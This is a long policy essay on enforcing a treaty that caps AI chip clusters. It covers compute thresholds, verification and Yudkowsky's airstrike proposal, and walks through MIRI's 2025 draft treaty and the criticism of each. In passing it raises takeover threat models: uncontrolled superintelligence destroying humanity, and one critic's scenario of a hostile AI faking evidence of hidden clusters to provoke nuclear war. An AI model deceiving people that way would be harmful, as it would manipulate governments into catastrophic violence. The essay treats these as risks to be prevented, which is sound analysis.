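# Enforcing an International Treaty on AI Chip Clusters: Inspection, Export Controls and the Use of Force

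## What a treaty on AI chip clusters would restrict, and what enforcing it means

Under an international treaty on AI chip clusters, states would cap, monitor or ban large groups of the specialised computer chips that companies use to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No government has signed one, but researchers have been writing drafts for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early full text that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites four more proposals from 2025 alone. The drafts differ in strictness, but they all limit the AI that anyone can build by limiting the hardware.

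Supporters want such a treaty for different reasons. The strictest drafts are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because their writers expect nobody could control it. This is the main concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They also hope for support from people who do not share this concern, since a halt would slow the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and ease a race that could tempt a government to strike first. Miotti's preamble lists much the same risks: uncontrolled systems, human misuse, and competition between countries and between companies.

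Others doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would escape control. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. Some people accept the danger but prefer another remedy, such as licensing developers, a joint international project, early help for those who defend against attacks, or racing ahead while holding rivals back. Scher and colleagues themselves concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, putting sensitive information at risk during inspections, hurting industry and financial markets, and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse.

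### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, with hundreds of billions or even trillions in the largest systems. Training sets those numbers. The computer feeds examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. A training run is one such process from start to finish.

Nearly all of this is simple arithmetic in enormous quantity, and an AI chip is a processor built to do many of these operations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2022, sold for $34,000 at its release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54%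 to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown.

Training a large AI model on one chip would take far too long, so developers connect thousands of chips with fast network links to work on it together. A set of chips connected this way is called a cluster. It usually fills a data center, or several buildings on one site.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. H100-equivalents allow comparison between clusters that use different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, so a thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents.

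### Why the proposals regulate hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual argument for regulating AI through chips. A large cluster is easy to spot because it packs thousands of chips into a big building that uses a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so whoever controls them can keep other people from using them. Inspectors can measure and check amounts of computing power, and only a handful of firms can make the chips.

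The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. An algorithm can fit in a research paper. A dataset or a finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. A government that wanted to ban a method of training would have to police what researchers know and tell each other, which is a much harder job than counting machines. (Some drafts try to do it anyway, alongside the hardware limits.)

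*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification, or how states check that others keep the rules, as a process of elimination: if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used only for permitted purposes, then nobody has the means for a secret dangerous project.

The drafters use hardware only as a stand-in for the ability of the finished system. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same ability, so Miotti's text provides for a yearly review of its limits. The kind of chip that matters may also change. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could break a treaty with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

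### How long a run takes

Some drafts work with a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the treaty requires monitoring or forbids the activity. A drafter can set it as a total (FLOP per training run) or as a capacity (FLOP per second, or number of chips), and simple division connects the two:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Sixteen chips would therefore perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days, and a run a hundred times larger takes about five years.

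| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and 10,000 H100s need roughly 10 megawatts of power, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

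The times in the table are rough. They assume that a cluster's speed grows in exact proportion to its number of chips, which overstates the speed of large clusters. But developers have learned to train with lower numerical precision, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic would take about half the time shown. The longest runs are mostly theoretical, because Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. A government that cannot buy more chips might accept a longer wait than a company would, but it is very unlikely to accept 79 years.

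Numerical precision also complicates treaty language. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a run that uses 8-bit numbers, however large the run.

### What real runs have used

Developers rarely publish these totals, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI places above 10²⁶, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Its successor, Grok 4, is the largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI also gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, another 2025 model. When it infers a run's size from the model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

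There is less evidence for 2026. In a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as "Spud". The reader reversed the division above, calculating that 200,000 H100s or their equivalent, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The guess fits the trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a year of such growth from Grok 4's total would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

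However, newer models do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, where the same spending brought larger gains. All these totals also leave out the experiments before the final run. A treaty that capped only single runs would not restrict those experiments unless its drafters counted them separately.

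At the lower end, Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which their draft would forbid new training. Based on the table, a cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat the DeepSeek run in about four months.

Clusters have grown along with training runs. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks had computing power equal to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, with the record doubling every seven months. By August 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. At 40% utilisation, that site could repeat GPT-4's training in about 13 hours.

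This matters for enforcement because of breakout time, the time a violator needs to finish what the treaty forbids once it openly stops complying. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets a company keep 10,000 unmonitored chips if it promises to stay below that limit. If the company broke its promise, it could train a banned model in three days, before any inspectorate or council of states could meet, establish the facts and act. The treaty therefore also needs to limit how many chips anyone may hold outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues set this limit at sixteen H100-equivalents, which would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

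The table also shows how much depends on accounting for "nearly all" chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. If governments missed 1% of them, 200,000 would be unaccounted for. If each of those matched an H100 and one owner had gathered and networked them all, that owner could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. That is a worst case; chips scattered among thousands of small owners are a much smaller worry.

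### Rules, monitoring and response

Any treaty on AI chip clusters needs rules that define what is forbidden, monitoring to show whether states comply, and a response when one does not. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the subject into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms, but these cover the same functions. Verification is part of monitoring, while enforcement here means whatever states do to prevent, stop or punish a violation.

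Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that chips in declared buildings are not used for forbidden work and that newly made chips go only into such buildings. Somebody must also find the chips that a state or company has hidden. Success at one task does little to make up for failure at another, so even perfect inspection of declared clusters is worth little if a rival has an undeclared one. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on declared buildings.

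A draft treaty can be least detailed about how states should respond to violations. Miotti's text is fairly exact about limits, and it requires states to report where they keep large concentrations of chips. For violations, it has states take "appropriate measures", report suspected violators to the United Nations Security Council and settle disputes peacefully, but it lists no penalties.

Self-interest might be enough to make a state comply. A government that fears the other side's AI more than it wants its own will keep to the limit so that the other side does too, knowing that a breach would free both. Each side needs to see what the other is doing, which is why Scher and colleagues make special provision for the United States and China to run independent checks. Each also needs something to offer in return. A small country with one hidden cluster has little to offer, and the big powers'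 mutual interest does nothing to stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

States can apply economic pressure by refusing to sell chips or the equipment for making them, freezing trade, or denying visas. They can also reward members with security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. But sanctions can take years to change a government's mind, while a violator with 100,000 chips needs only 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Export controls avoid this problem if they keep the cluster from being built.

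The remaining option is force: sabotage, seizure of the chips, or an attack on the building that houses them. Force can be faster than sanctions, but the target might respond with war. It also raises questions that calculations about chips can't settle. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but a government deciding whether to bomb a data center would have to consider all three. It might have the aircraft to destroy the site but no legal right to do so, or a sound legal case but no ally willing to help.

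## Yudkowsky's 2023 call to strike rogue data centers, and the dispute over it

The best-known call to use force to uphold limits on AI chips came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at MIRI. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023, the same day as an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. He expected a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth, and he thought that learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years.

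### What the article proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated the deal.

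Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should fear a breach of the halt more than war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

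The threat therefore covered states that had not signed the treaty. This was the only case Yudkowsky discussed, and he soon confirmed that he meant to include nuclear powers.

In the article, Yudkowsky did not define how large a "large" cluster is, name a body to decide when someone has crossed the line, or set a standard of evidence beyond what intelligence agencies report. A government trying to avoid an airstrike could not have known whether the limit was 1,000 chips or 100,000. Later drafters filled some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues, for example, set a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents.

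### Two clarifications and a remark he withdrew

Yudkowsky added a note on March 30 to answer people who had called the article a call for violence. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that a treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He had named these harms so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and noted that people who say they oppose violence rarely mean that they oppose the police.

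A second note, on March 31, dealt with nuclear weapons. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the coalition would destroy the data center with conventional weapons and accept the risk that its owner would respond with nuclear ones. He had not proposed a nuclear strike on anyone, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China believe that a large cluster in Russia might kill everyone, and Russia has promised nuclear retaliation for any attack on it. He thought the three countries would attack anyway and should say so well in advance, because Russia might otherwise build the cluster expecting them to back down. He added that they should give this warning even if they were wrong about the danger, since Russia would still need to know what they would do.

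The claim that he wanted to use nuclear weapons on data centers comes from an interview on the podcast *Bankless*, not from the TIME article. In the interview, which MIRI published as a transcript two weeks before the article, Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world could get to a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia for building too large a cluster. He was trying to picture a world that had survived, and he saw no path to it. He later withdrew the remark and apologised for the phrasing, explaining that he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse the idea as policy.

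Press accounts have often been loose with the TIME text as well. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is harsh but has some basis, given how Yudkowsky ranked the two dangers. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* summarizes him as willing to "airstrike any country" that tries to build new clusters, which changes the target from a building to a country. Yudkowsky also objects to the shorter phrase "bombing datacenters" because it leaves out the international ban that would have to come first. The phrase describes the method accurately, but a reader who knew nothing else could take it as advice to a lone bomber.

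### The attack on Sam Altman's home and the 2026 essay

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an outside gate on fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police say the suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

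The suspect had written about "our impending extinction" through AI. Local News Matters (2026) reported that officers also found a document that allegedly called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

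Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) and restated his proposal. Governments would gather the expensive AI chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and would use force only against those who defied the ban.

Yudkowsky also explained more fully why he treats such force differently from a firebomb. He calls the force used by a well-functioning state predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rules and only a few known bodies may enforce them. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, can expect not to be shot. Even if a law is bad, people can avoid the force behind it by obeying, but they cannot reliably avoid violence from an unknown number of angry strangers.

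Yudkowsky argues that individual violence would achieve nothing in any case. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the lab, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research, he says, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people. Only a worldwide limit would help, and no lone attacker can impose one.

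Yudkowsky adds that violence reduces public support for a movement. The evidence for this is weaker than he implies. A 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments by Orazani and colleagues found that news reports of nonviolent protest made readers somewhat more favourable to the protesters' cause, while reports of violent protest had no clear effect. His argument about replaceable executives does not depend on this claim about public support.

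Some readers accepted the value of predictable force but doubted that states reliably provide it. One, who lives in Russia, replied under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the Russian government writes laws so broad that everyone breaks them, and can then punish anyone it likes. A chip treaty could likewise fail to protect states that obey it. A state can avoid a strike only if it knows the limit, receives a warning and can prove that it has complied. If it is wrongly accused, it has no cluster to shut down. One critic of the TIME article suggested that a hostile AI might fake evidence of hidden clusters to start a nuclear war.

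The essay comes closer to meeting these conditions than the article did. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China would first tell North Korea that the project terrifies them and that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders must know how that would end for them, but he would go ahead with the strike despite that possibility.

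### Nuclear brinkmanship

Many critics still consider this nuclear brinkmanship, because bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war even if the attacker uses conventional bombs. One critic imagined the roles reversed, with China's president, Xi Jinping, becoming convinced that AI was about to kill everyone and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombed Silicon Valley's data centers.

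The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%, arguing that Washington would suspect a bluff and expect further demands if it gave in. It would probably speed up its AI research and move its data centers somewhere safer. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

Under Yudkowsky's plan, unlike in this scenario, the coalition's members would have closed their own large clusters and would ask outsiders only to accept the same limit. A government can give in to that demand more easily than to one from a rival that keeps its own AI. But a leader who does not believe in the danger would still see foreigners threatening to bomb a valuable national project, and might well respond as the critic expects.

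People also disagree about the strike because they start from different probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the cluster will cause human extinction if nobody stops it, and *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let *q* be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and *L* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Leaving aside the people killed in the strike itself, it does more good than harm if:

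*s* × *p* > *q* × *L*

Suppose that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. The strike is then worth it if *p* is above 10%. Yudkowsky puts *p* close to 100%, so on these numbers the strike is clearly worth it to him, while someone who puts it at 2% would reject it. The critic who raised the Chinese ultimatum conceded that the plan might make sense for a person as certain of doom as Yudkowsky.

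Even certain doom does not justify a strike that would do little to prevent it. If the target has a second cluster or can rebuild quickly, *s* might be only 5%, and the strike would then only break even if *p* were 100%. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the firebomber, arguing that desperation does not make a useless act useful. His case for airstrikes therefore requires a coalition that can find the other clusters and cut off the supply of new chips.

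The formula applies once a cluster exists. Yudkowsky hopes the threat alone would keep anyone from building one, so that the coalition would never have to strike. Critics reply that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could adopt gentler measures, such as sanctions, a cutoff of chip supplies, or enormous spending on safety research. That is a good reason to try such measures first, and Yudkowsky also puts diplomacy before airstrikes. But they would be less useful against a cluster a few weeks from finishing its training run.

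### A treaty that covers outsiders

Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also objected to the word "treaty". They argued that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce it, and that talk of an agreement "with teeth" hides a threat of war. A commenter under the text of the TIME article knew of no treaty that lets its members use force against a non-member that has not attacked one of them first. Even when fear of nuclear proliferation was at its height, governments never signed an agreement to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

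Yudkowsky had already granted much of this in his note of March 31. He agreed that most treaties bind only those who sign them, and called an alliance that threatens outsiders "extraordinary". He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The commenter thought Israel had made the right decision but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it. The strike is therefore a precedent for bombing but not for an agreement that authorises it.

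The critics are right about the label, because Yudkowsky is proposing both an agreement among members and a military warning to outsiders, who have consented to neither. He accepts this because he thinks a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. He believes a few determined powers could save everyone even if Russia stayed out.

Outsiders may still be more willing to comply if they had a say. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues generally that rules are legitimate only if the people expected to follow them helped shape them. It notes that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, for rivals as well as friends. A coalition could at least invite every country to the negotiations before threatening any of them, though this would not settle whether it could lawfully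 attack a country that refused.

### Broken promises and empty threats

A critic of the 2026 essay agreed with Yudkowsky about individual violence, but denied that international law could do better, because powerful states ignore it when they want to. His main example was the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty when it agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and no other signatory sent troops to stop it. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still built nuclear weapons.

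The evidence from these cases is mixed. North Korea tested its first bomb 21 years after it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may have slowed down even a determined violator. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and other countries have sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money since Russia invaded. Western leaders also did not think the invasion threatened their own people's survival, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that the enforcers of an AI treaty would believe their people's survival was at stake.

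Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises about its security. Given that experience, a careful government asked to give up its chips would want its rivals to give up theirs at the same pace, with inspectors watching.

The critic's deeper point was that governments act on what they believe, even if it is wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because both expected to lose it, but many people think the first country to build superintelligence will win, which gives every government a reason to cheat. The critic suspected that everyone would lose, but he saw little chance of agreement about the danger before it was too late. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that a shock such as mass unemployment could shift opinions quickly, which is possible but not something anyone can plan a treaty around.

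Even governments that believed in the danger might not carry out their threats. The critic described a pattern in which leaders announce the strongest possible commitment, retreat partway and declare success. To enforce an AI treaty, they would have to follow through against nuclear-armed states, perhaps more than once. Defenders of the treaty point to Iran, which has been under sanctions for decades. But sanctions carry much less risk for the countries that impose them than an airstrike that could start a nuclear war.

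Yudkowsky wants the threat stated plainly because he thinks many wars start when one side fails to predict what the other will do. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A reader under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed this account, saying that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was sure the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, Hitler did not believe Britain's warning, and plainer words might not have helped. A coalition could make its threat more convincing by first shutting down its own most profitable data centers, which would show that its fear was real.

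### Whom a weak treaty restrains

The same critic argued that a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because only careful developers would obey it. The most safety-conscious frontier company would stop its research while authoritarian governments continued theirs in secret. He cited the precedent of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 until the early 1990s. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western intelligence missed it for most of that time.

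Biopreparat shows that a ban does little when nobody checks compliance, as the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The critic doubted that inspectors could do much better with AI chips. He argued that chips are far more common than enriched uranium, and that a country might spread its training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers or find methods that need less computing power. If he is right about detection, his conclusion is hard to reject.

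The danger of cheating also depends on how far behind the cheating country starts. One defender of the treaty thought that China would need at least a decade to catch up if the United States stopped, while Scher and colleagues expect it to need about six months. If the shorter estimate is right, China would soon take the lead by secretly ignoring the treaty, so the United States could not safely rely on China's word.

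### The case for a narrow mandate

Some opponents say that banning superintelligence would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Governments then slowed the spread of those weapons for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, never had to run anyone's daily life. A ban on smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data center would change very little for almost everybody.

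That reply works only if the enforcement body has a narrow mandate. A government might let foreign inspectors look for large clusters if they can do nothing else. It will be much less willing if they can also rule on privacy, jobs or what chatbots may say, because each extra power gives some country a reason to refuse and gives the body's strongest members another way to interfere. A narrow mandate also eases the fear of endless demands in the Chinese ultimatum scenario, because the target can see where the demands stop.

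According to *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, negotiators of the pandemic treaty never agreed on what it was for. Some wanted fair access to vaccines, while others wanted money for climate problems, stronger supply chains or protection for animal and plant health, so they ended up with a mixture of proposals and essentially no binding commitments. By contrast, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* opens with a single aim: no party may develop or deploy superintelligence. The draft was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares.

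Keeping the mandate narrow would get harder as the cap on computing power fell. Inspectors who began with a few hundred huge data centers might later have to check university computer rooms, and then research that makes training more efficient. Governments that had agreed to the first task might never have agreed to the others. They could require members to vote on each extension of the mandate, but any member that wanted to keep its chips could then try to block the extension.

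## The draft treaty of November 2025 and its clause on force

Yudkowsky's article did not define a forbidden cluster or say who would judge the evidence against one. In November 2025, Scher and three other colleagues of his at MIRI published a draft agreement that tries to do both. The twelfth of its fifteen articles lets member states sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of anyone who breaks the ban. Scher and colleagues offer the agreement as an example, call their numbers best guesses, and accept that no government is ready to sign. They had put an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a disclaimer: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

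### Limits on training and on clusters

Members promise not to develop superintelligence, which the drafters define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the drafters limit the amount of computing instead:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may do further training on a finished model, including any model from before the agreement.
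- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must first report its code, data and planned FLOP, and both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must approve the run in writing.

The 10²³ limit deals with models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released models, but the cap would limit how much people could improve them. The drafters also avoid the gap in Miotti's 32-bit definition of a FLOP. Inspectors would count a run's operations both in the format it uses and as 16-bit equivalents, and take the higher figure.

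Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be housed in a monitored facility. States have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all such clusters and bring them in, and must then update a register of them every 90 days. Private companies can keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would also track new chips from the factory onward and normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

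Someone could try to evade the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones. The draft treaty therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. The November version added a limit on total memory to make it harder to spread a training run over many small groups of chips.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. One reader thought the sixteen-chip limit too strict, since such a cluster would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and suggested 64 chips. The drafters instead judge the limit against their own ceiling. They calculate that sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. These assumptions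 favour a cheater more than the 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation used for the table above. With 64 chips, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take six months.

### Why the drafters also ban research

These limits would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes *C* FLOP to train today, an equally able one would take this much after *t* years:

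*C* ÷ 3*ᵗ*

An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would therefore take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Anyone with sixteen H100s could then spend about a week training a model as capable as one the agreement now forbids, without telling anybody. To keep the same margin, the coalition would have to cut the cluster limit a hundredfold, from sixteen H100s to about a sixth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would have reason to search people's homes. The drafters think that would be wrong even if it were possible.

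Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A jump like that might give the coalition no time to adjust its limits. An approach quite unlike today's might also need few or no AI chips, which would make a cap on chips nearly useless.

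The research ban would cover training methods that greatly increase an AI system's general ability or reduce the computing needed to reach it, methods for training AI across scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. A committee would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

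Each member would punish violators under its own laws. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Such monitoring may be practical for today's methods, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. However, Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach unnoticed, so the ban is weakest against one of the dangers they use to justify it.

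The drafters have also had trouble deciding what research to ban. The version on the book's website covered any improvement in the methods behind frontier models and all research into AI other than machine learning. The November text covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. The narrower wording allows more harmless research but leaves scientists less certain about what is legal. One drafter later said the team had no good answers about the details.

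Some people who also want to slow AI down object that the ban would hold back safety research. They would rather build somewhat stronger models under tight control and use them for that research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first models strong enough to help much may be impossible to trust. People who think such models can be controlled will still think the ban gives up the best research tool.

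The agreement lets owners keep running existing models on monitored chips because, in August 2025, the drafters thought that models then in use could not obviously do much to advance AI. That reasoning is outdated, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A state could respect every training limit while its permitted models searched for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to find out what those models were working on, which the drafters expected to be much harder than noticing a training run.

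### Who runs the agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others and would decide by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. This would let the coalition react to a sudden advance, but a legal cluster could become illegal from one day to the next.

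MIRI's earlier version, on the book's website, proposed something closer to a United Nations agency. Its fifteen-member council would have consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other parties. Eight votes would have been enough to order an inspection anywhere, including in the United States or China. The drafters dropped this plan because they expect the two leading powers to trust only their own intelligence services. Under the November draft, both governments receive everything the technical body learns and can run their own checks.

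Taiwan needs a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. The drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### A suspected violation, day by day

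Suppose one member's satellites photograph an undeclared building in another member state, and analysts think it holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under Article XI, the accuser notifies the other government, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the building. The drafters borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days.

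An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can ask the council for a challenge inspection under Article X. The accused must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. In the meantime, other members may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable names ready.

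No country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. The quota protects members from harassment, though a cheater could try to use it up with decoy buildings. The council can raise the quota only by consensus.

If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of the cluster, and military strikes on the hardware.

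| Step | Deadline | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | The accused, by staying silent |
| Accused state explains | 5 days | The accused, by staying silent |
| Council orders an inspection | None | The United States or China |
| Accused state opens the site | 24 hours | The accused, by refusing |
| Council orders penalties or recommends force | None | The United States or China |
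| A member uses force on its own judgment | None | Nobody |

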